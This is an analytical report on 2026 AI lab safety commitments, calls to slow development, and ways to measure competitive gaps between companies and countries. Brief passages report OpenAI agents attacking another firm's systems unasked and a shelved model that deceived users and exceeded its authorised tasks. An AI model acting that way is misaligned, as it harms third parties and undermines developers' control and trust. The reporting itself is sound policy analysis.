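Karnofsky stresses that Anthropic always had the right to revise the policy. He accepts that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", or giving up its ability to change course, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

A commenter on his post objected that employees had encouraged the impression. The commenter wrote that employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in this way and that outsiders should hold Anthropic to its thresholds. The commenter had also warned them that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it, but they had dismissed the warning.

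Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher whom the commenter quoted, replied that he had been answering a different complaint. He had said that the policy made its conditions for pausing clear, not that Anthropic would never change them. Other readers said people had relied on the promise when choosing careers. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what to whom.

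The published policy is better evidence than private conversations, which are hard to verify, or statements by employees, who do not always speak for their company. Anthropic had called the policy a public commitment and put the clause about competitors in a footnote. A reader who knew that Anthropic might revise the policy could still reasonably expect the company to pause if a dangerous model arrived before the safeguards.

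The commenter's warning about security also weakens the claim that Anthropic learned only from experience that its goals were unachievable. Karnofsky says he already thought when the policies began that theft by governments would be impossible to prevent if powerful AI came very soon. He expected companies to push back on unrealistic requirements or eventually "figure something out".

### GovAI's verdict and the record since

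Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but viewed it more favourably as they studied it. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could retain its promise to pause and carry it out, which would mean falling behind. It could retain the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate the risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something in exchange. They preferred the last option because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment a company will not keep.

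They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have brought public scrutiny, and perhaps regulators. Anthropic would attract less attention if it reported that the risk was too high but defended the release. This worries them less than it worries others because they never thought a pause was likely. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reporting.

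They think Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on what rivals did, such as a minimum level of staff or spending for its safety goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain capability. A competitor's progress would give Anthropic little reason to abandon measures that require so few resources.

In the rewrite, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections, or better ones, whatever its rivals do. As written, this is firmer than before, since the 2024 clause could have allowed Anthropic to lower even these protections. But Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to maintain them.

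Anthropic also agreed to publish a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. It agreed to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals that it grades itself on as well. It has published both. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October it finished building an automated system for finding jailbreaks, almost three months early. The system was meant to do at least as well as all the outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them.

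METR carried out a partial outside review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August, with access to a private version and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold for automated research. Zinner reports that METR calculated that the private figures implied a 1.97-fold acceleration in progress, just short of the doubling that defines the threshold, and that METR thought the public version understated this. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

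Concern about competitors limits what the public can learn from the reports. Anthropic said it redacted information that could "accelerate other AI developers". METR could not pass on Anthropic's forecasts for its future models, among other things. Anthropic had based its November announcement that it had met the threshold on this kind of evidence.

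## September to December 2026: calls to slow down within the race

Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, citing competitors among its reasons. Less than seven months later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI was advancing too fast and that every company in the race should slow down. Employees of the leading companies had already asked for the means to slow down.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI labs (later 1,324, according to Willison) published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools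 for pacing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that asking only for the tools allowed people who thought a slowdown premature to sign.

The signatories disagreed about much else. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he considered a plan better than a panicked response to a crisis. OpenAI endorsed the letter cautiously, saying the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

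According to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky objected, "It is their company. They could just stop." His objection has more force against Amodei, who signed the letter and can order a slowdown at Anthropic, than against a researcher who can only resign. The signatories cited competition as the reason they don't just stop. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back.

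### Amodei's September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing AI progress without halting it, and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group that was more capable but no better behaved could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

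Neither reason depends on how close a rival is. Competition enters his argument as an explanation of why companies do not slow down by themselves, and his plan has three steps to deal with it:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks.
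3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, whatever its rivals did. The second needs help from governments, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Some suspicion is reasonable, since an agreement to hold back new models could protect the companies' profits as well as the public.

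Amodei also explained why he had changed his mind. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He now thinks current models are good subjects for that research, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

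*Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman's reply from the same day, in which he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators similar access. He had moved some way from OpenAI's earlier wording, "at some point in the future". Musk wrote, "Dario is right."

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A rule that keeps every company in its current position hurts the leader least. This doesn't explain why Altman and Musk agreed, since their companies would have stayed in second place or lower. But agreeing in a short post committed them to little, and only Altman promised anything specific.

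Governments were less receptive. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that Trump rejected pacing as a gift to China and called the idea behind it a "sick conspiracy". China's commerce ministry was also hostile, as *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) describes. In the same essay that proposed co-operation with China, Amodei had asked Washington to stop selling it powerful chips. The two requests are consistent if tighter controls lengthen the American lead and so leave more time to negotiate, but Beijing had little reason to welcome a plan that began by weakening its position. Relations improved somewhat, and by November Amodei was applauding the White House for steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

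### The shelved model and the White House accord

On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

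OpenAI held back a finished product while its rivals were close, which executives who make urgency claims usually say a company cannot do. But the decision also served OpenAI commercially, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product, and another accident like July's could have hurt its business more than a missed launch. The delay was also short, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

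The next day, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia went to the White House, and the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump now prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of control. A company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor check it again, and have an independent committee of the board oversee all three.

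The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start".

None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. That probably made agreement easier, because an audit costs every signatory roughly the same and changes nobody's place in the race. A speed limit would affect companies differently, depending on who was ahead when it began. The accord shows that close American rivals can accept common safety rules at the same time, which removes one excuse for not having them. It leaves out Chinese companies, and signatories that ignore it risk only their reputations.

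### Six weeks and fourteen days

On 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. The law would also impose a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and give the government ways to pace the frontier as a whole. He then described what Anthropic was doing without waiting for the law.

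Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Amodei said he would extend it if necessary. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Amodei suggested that the law start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

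Amodei called a six-week pause in pretraining "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely separated by more than a few months and rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Executives seldom put numbers on the gap, and he did so to show how much Anthropic was giving up by slowing down. If "a few months" means three, six weeks is nearly half of Anthropic's largest usual lead over an American rival, and it is 12 to 23 per cent of a lead of 6 to 12 months over China.

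The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the group's model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so a model that starts training in January can use what the company's researchers learn in November and December.

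The 14-day wait would matter more, because it applies to every new frontier model and slows the process Amodei is most worried about. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic keeps it up, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. All these figures are medians of wide ranges.

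Lifland's larger disagreement with Amodei is about China. He reads Amodei as believing that the United States can make the risks very small mostly by slowing down at home. The AI Futures Project thinks reducing the risks that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable".

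Amodei's estimates partly support Lifland's argument. In September he hoped for an extra year or two, and in November he put the American lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If American companies took two extra years and Chinese companies kept their present pace, China would reach the critical level first. Amodei's answer is to slow China as well by restricting its access to chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this and agrees that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. That may be true of precautions that last a few months, but a delay of one or two years would require export controls to work much better than they have so far, or China to agree to slow down.

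On 7 December Fox Business reported that Amodei would support a pause as part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, adds that Amodei warned against the United States delaying alone. A week earlier he had announced a six-week delay at Anthropic, but this is compatible with his warning because a delay of that length at one company would not use up the country's lead.

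### "Not a safe AI company"

Anthropic's critics did not think it was slowing down meaningfully. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that critics accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the pledge Anthropic had dropped in February. Both safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster signed the statement, as did the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 names.

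Amodei's second essay, published twelve days after the statement, answers the charge of racing, whether or not he meant it to. He says Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top" by showing that careful practices are possible, so that recruits and customers come to expect them from other companies. He denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

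The answer is only partly convincing. In the same essay he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which is a reason to rush. He also concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can still set an example from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz argues that if Anthropic can get others to do better from second place, losing the lead would harm its mission less than its leaders suggest when they explain why they cannot stop.

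### Slowing down alone

Taken literally, the claim that no company can slow down alone is false. OpenAI paused some of its training after the July incident and then shelved a model, and Anthropic delayed one. Neither company seems to have suffered much. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of Amodei's announcement. Investors plainly did not treat the delay as a disaster, though share prices move for many reasons and investors may have judged a six-week delay too short to matter.

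A more careful version of the claim is that no company can slow down long enough to make the world much safer. These events hardly test that. If the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, Anthropic also loses only about two or three days of its lead in developing them. A company that delayed by six months would lose far more, and no frontier developer has tried that.

The companies also had their own reasons to slow down. Better security for a model's weights keeps rivals from stealing them, and shelving a deceptive model spares OpenAI angry customers. The prisoner's dilemma applies only when a delay hurts the company and mostly benefits other people.

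Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, also slowed down that autumn. A reader of StanislavKrym's post observed that safety problems had held OpenAI back by about the same amount, and OpenAI wrote in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Another reader asked whether Anthropic's delay was real, since the company might have just finished pretraining some models and needed its computers for the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement, though embedded evaluators with access to the company's training plans could.

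A better test may come in January. If Anthropic's model still falls short of the new standard and OpenAI is ready to train its next model, Amodei will have to decide whether to extend the delay, as he said he would, while OpenAI pulls ahead.

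## How to check whether competitors are close

Readers can check a claim that "a competitor is close" only if the speaker specifies which rival, which capability, by what date, with what probability, and whose evidence supports it.

In an essay on competition with China, Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, democracies have "a commanding lead" in AI, and in the other, the Chinese Communist Party "is competitive at the near-frontier". Neither phrase comes with a number, so in 2028 people could look at the same models and disagree about which scenario had come true. A version that anyone could check might read:

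> If US chip controls stay as they are now, there is a 40 per cent chance that on 31 December 2028 the best released Chinese model will score at least as high on the Epoch Capabilities Index as the best American model did on 31 August. This estimate is based on the index's published scores up to November 2026.

The date, threshold and probability here are invented, but a company that bases its lobbying on such a claim should be able to provide its own.

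People who bet on forecasts already write this way. The prediction market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, on Manifold, settles on the highest score reported by 31 December and includes a rule for what happens if the scoring method changes. Traders at one point gave a 29 per cent chance to a score between 170 and 175. The record in mid-November was 174. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts more loosely that a Chinese lab will overtake the American frontier "on a major leaderboard". A lab could top one leaderboard for a day while trailing on the others, and people would disagree about whether the prediction had come true.

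### What an index measures

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the research group combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into its Capabilities Index. Epoch uses a technique from educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, multiplied by a number for how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates the capabilities, the difficulties and these multipliers together from the results it has collected. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to its *FAQ*.

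Epoch AI found that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals roughly 26 days of progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 11 November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released two days earlier, had scored 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

At the usual rate of progress, OpenAI would need a little over four months to gain the five points that would take it to 174. But no Anthropic model had passed OpenAI's score of 169 before 9 November, two days before the report, so measured by how long ago Anthropic overtook it, OpenAI was only two days behind. A speaker who wants to sound alarmed can use either figure, depending on the occasion. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the order may already have changed.

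The scores are uncertain too. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99 per cent probability that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only 72 per cent that it is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A claim that OpenAI had overtaken Opus 5.5 would therefore have had more than a one in four chance of being wrong. Looking only at record holders also introduces bias, because the top model in a noisy ranking is more likely than most to have a score that overstates its capability.

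Percentages can make gaps look smaller than they are. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index as saying that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. On Epoch's scale, a score of 174 is only 3 per cent higher than 169, but the difference represents about four months of progress. The percentage would also change if Epoch had set the zero point of its scale elsewhere.

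An average across abilities can obscure how competitors compare on the one that matters for a decision. When Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend. A rival could be close to Anthropic overall but far behind in hacking, or the reverse.

### Testing a rival's model independently

In June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and said its coding ability was roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A week later, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that the model had "rocked the internet" by matching models like Opus 4.8 at tasks that require many independent steps.

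CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Claude Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai had named.

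The size of the gap depended heavily on the test. These are some of CAISI's results, in per cent:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School competition mathematics (public) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science questions (public) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in software (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
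| Building attacks on a web browser's code (public) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

All four models score near the maximum on the mathematics test, so it can no longer measure a gap, and the scores don't show that China has caught up. For the same reason, SemiAnalysis, a research firm, judges open models from 2022 to 2024 by the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

Another weakness of public tests is that models may have been trained on the questions, or on very similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models trailed closed ones by 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. Those figures describe an earlier set of models, but the difference between them is a good reason to ask whether a rival's score comes from questions that could have been in its training data.

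CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to win, and outsiders cannot rerun its private test. However, it used the settings Z.ai recommended and reproduced Z.ai's own results on two public benchmarks, so it probably did not lower the model's scores by running it badly. Small choices can affect scores, which were 5–10 per cent lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied.

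CAISI's estimates differ for other abilities and models. It judged GLM-5.2's hacking skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, which was only four months older. In April, it had estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier.

Defenders can use the gap in hacking ability to judge how long they have before anyone can download today's most dangerous capabilities without safeguards. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, calls this "preparation time". It estimated the gap between open and closed models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, at the upper end of the four-to-seven-month range.

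### Counting days between releases

The most recent estimate of the general gap comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which the machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka published on 3 December 2026. Using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, he counted back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high.

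Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was the best open-weight model, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed. A lag measured this way grows by one day each day until a better open model appears, then drops. Moonshot's executives could therefore correctly quote 64 days, and its critics 93, by choosing different dates.

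The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Comparing closed models with open ones is therefore different from comparing the United States with China, even though the best open models are Chinese. A Chinese company might also have a closed model better than anything it has released for download.

Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, in the first part of 2026. At the frontier's long-term trend of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take almost seven months, so the frontier was probably rising faster than that. This is another reason to state whether a gap in months was measured from dates or converted from points.

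Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) similarly puts open models 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a 4.4-month lead means they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, says on the same page that open models have "caught up". Whether a 1.74-fold difference matters depends on the task.

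Release dates also leave out how long a company holds a finished model before releasing it. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* estimates that Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic tend to take months. The gap between when two companies finished equally capable models is the gap between their releases, plus the time the leader held its model, minus the time the follower held its own. If Anthropic had held Fable 5.1 for 90 days and Moonshot had held Kimi K3.1 Pro for 7, the 64-day gap between releases would mean a 147-day gap between finishing dates.

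A company that spends longer on safety tests will look closer to its rivals in public charts than it really is. Someone at the company could then cite those charts as a reason to shorten the tests.

### Counting chips

Tests measure models that a rival has already finished. To check a claim about next year, it helps to know how much computing power the rival has, because that limits how many large experiments it can run.

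Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates the site's capacity from satellite photographs, the kind of evidence that had exposed the error about Soviet missiles. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat these could remove, and so how much electricity the computers inside could use. Water vapour and moving fans suggested which buildings were running. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were in the racks.

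They concluded that the site was running about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C does about 76 per cent of the work of an Nvidia H100, a common unit of comparison, so the total came to about 81,000 H100-equivalents. This is about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Their 90 per cent interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which would be 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for that site were exact.

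Comparing only the biggest sites leaves out the rest of each country's computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10 per cent to China, a ratio of about seven to one. The gap in chip production is larger. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expected Huawei to produce roughly 25 times less total computing power than Nvidia. A speaker could therefore describe China's disadvantage as 7-fold in installed chips, 14-fold at the biggest sites or 25-fold in new production.

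All three figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article citing the South China Morning Post, put these at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, or about twelve Horingers, and gave a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The United States has since moved to restrict such rentals, so the forecast may be too high.

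Computing power is also a poor guide to how many months behind a competitor is. China has stayed within a few months of the leader despite having only a seventh of the chips. Its labs may use their chips more efficiently or be getting help from American models.

### The gaps in late 2026

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The gap never fell below four months and once reached 14. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, put the American lead at six to nine months. The main estimates are these:

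| Leader and follower | Gap | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | 5 points: about 4 months of progress, or 2 days since Anthropic passed OpenAI | 11 November 2026 | Bogaart and colleagues |
| US, China | 7 months on average, range 4–14 | since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| US, China | 6–9 months | 12 November 2026 | Freedom Frequency |
| Closed, open-weight | 93 days | 3 December 2026 | Raschka |
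| Closed, open-weight, in hacking | 6–7 months | 16 October 2026 | Barry |

The leading American companies are so close that a single release can change their order. China is probably three to nine months behind. The lower estimates come from general tests of released models, and the higher ones come from harder tests and expert judgement. The best open-weight models are three to seven months behind, depending on the ability measured.

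The American lead may soon grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that export controls and a crackdown on copying could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. No test has yet confirmed this forecast.

### What outsiders cannot see

A public estimate can miss a model that a rival has finished but not released. Interconnects expresses little doubt that the unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic are well ahead of those at Z.ai and Moonshot. But an outsider cannot tell which of two American companies has the better unreleased models.

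Outsiders also struggle to see how a rival got its results. *Distillation* means training one model on another's answers, which costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists copied outputs, smuggled Nvidia chips and chips rented abroad as the American resources that kept Chinese companies close to the frontier. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models at building attacks on software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. A model trained this way might learn well from the answers a company gives its customers but learn little about what the company's safeguards block.

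Two rivals with the same score can pose quite different threats if one of them depends on copying the leader. When the leader slows down, the copier has fewer new abilities to imitate, so the gap may shrink by less than the length of the delay. A rival with its own chips and methods would keep closing in.

If another government stole the weights of an unreleased model, its country's labs could catch up overnight, and public benchmarks would not show this until someone released or used the model. IFP, an American think tank, argues that companies racing each other spend too little on security because protecting against China's best state-backed hackers could make them fall behind. An American company that rushes because of an American rival could therefore make it easier for China to catch up with both.

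### What insiders can see

A company's board can ask what the company's own unreleased models can do, when it finished them, how long testing took and whether anyone has broken into its systems. It can also ask whether managers have seen customers leave for a rival or only expect them to. But the board usually knows little about the rival's unreleased models beyond what recruits, customers and investors say, so directors should ask which of these sources a claim relies on.

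An evaluator with an employee's access to several companies could compare their unreleased models directly. It could protect trade secrets by telling each board only whether the gap was more or less than three months. It would need to run the same tests on each company's models in the same week for the comparison to be fair.

Governments can get information that neither companies nor evaluators can. CAISI tested versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with some safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not make the models look weaker than they were. Intelligence agencies may also learn about secret data centres, smuggled chips or theft in other countries. But much of what the US government knows about American models depends on companies sharing it voluntarily, and CNAS (2025), a think tank in Washington, expected this sharing to become less reliable as companies had more to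 lose from transparency. Agencies can also have a stake in the answer, as the US Air Force did when it estimated how many missiles the Soviet Union had.

### A three-month lead and a six-week delay

Once a board has an estimate of the gap, it can work out what a delay would cost:

new lead = old lead − own delay + rival's delay

If a company with a three-month lead (about 13 weeks) stops for six weeks while its rival keeps its pace, its lead shrinks to about 7 weeks. If safety problems delay the rival by four weeks in the same period, the lead is about 11 weeks. The stop doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the original estimate. If the lead might have been anywhere from 4 to 22 weeks and the rival isn't delayed, the company could end up anywhere from 2 weeks behind to 16 weeks ahead.

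A company's lead is the difference between two arrival dates. The date on which a dangerous capability first exists anywhere is the earlier of the two, and this is the date that matters most to people outside both companies. A delay can affect these quantities very differently. Suppose Calder would reach the capability in week 40 and its rival Vantry in week 53:

| Delay | Calder arrives | Vantry arrives | Calder's lead | The capability first exists |
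|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | week 40 | week 53 | 13 weeks | week 40 |
| Calder, 6 weeks | week 46 | week 53 | 7 weeks | 6 weeks later |
| Calder, 20 weeks | week 60 | week 53 | 7 weeks behind | 13 weeks later |
| Vantry, 6 weeks | week 40 | week 59 | 19 weeks | no later |

By waiting, Calder can delay the capability by no more than its lead, because Vantry will have it in week 53. When Vantry waits, it falls six weeks further behind Calder and the rest of the world gains nothing.

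The table assumes that a delay stops all the work. If Calder delays only the training of its next model while its researchers keep working, it may release that model six weeks late and lose half its market lead, yet reach the dangerous capability only a few days later. This is how Amodei and the AI Futures Project could judge Anthropic's six-week delay so differently. An executive who says a delay would be harmful should therefore say whether the company would lose customers, its research lead or time before the danger arrives.

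### Scoring past claims

If a company has made several urgency claims, others can examine its record, provided somebody wrote the claims down at the time. People who reconstruct a forecast afterwards tend to remember it as closer to what happened than it was. The record of each claim should include the exact words, the date, the probability, the evidence and the test that will settle the question.

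The entry also has to include any condition attached to the forecast. If the forecast is that Vantry will overtake Calder "unless we shorten our tests", and Calder shortens them, the forecast is void, like Musk's "0%" for OpenAI, and counts as neither a success nor a failure. To get a forecast it can check whatever it decides, a board can ask for a second one that its decision will hardly affect, such as the score Vantry's best model will reach by June.

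A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a 10 per cent forecast was accurate. Even when ten independent events are each correctly given a 10 per cent chance, there is a 35 per cent chance that none happens.

A series of confident claims is more informative than a single one. Suppose Calder's chief executive has said eight times that Vantry had an 80 per cent chance of catching up by a certain date, and Vantry caught up in time only three times. If the 80 per cent figure were right and the eight cases were independent, there would be only about a 1 per cent chance of Vantry catching up three times or fewer. But claims about one rival in one period tend to be wrong together, so the eight claims are weaker evidence than this suggests.

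A common way to score such a record is to square the difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), then average the squares. A lower score is better. The chief executive scores (3 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.64) ÷ 8, or 0.415. Someone who said 50 per cent every time would have scored 0.25.

If a company has repeatedly said that rivals were two months behind, and later evidence indicated they were five months behind, its board should expect the next estimate to be too low as well. Errors in both directions would suggest ordinary uncertainty.

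Several current estimates are specific enough to record now and check later. To check Ahmed's estimate of nine months against new test results in 2027, somebody must first choose an index and a date. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2028, and new satellite photographs will show whether Huawei has installed the cooling to support them.

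## Whether a close competitor justifies dropping a commitment

Suppose Calder's board has measured its lead over Vantry, and it really is only two months. The chief executive's best argument for cutting the 90-day tests is that Calder's caution protects nobody if Vantry pulls ahead. As *Who Can Say No?* (2026) puts it, "Each company can slow its own pace. None can slow the others." The public faces the risk from every developer's models, and Calder controls only its own.

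Anthropic cited a collective action problem when it rewrote its policy in 2026. A company that tests for longer alone loses time and customers, while everyone, including its rivals, benefits from a safer model. Each company therefore does less testing than they would all choose together. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race once there are enough of them, even though reaching AGI then has negative expected value.

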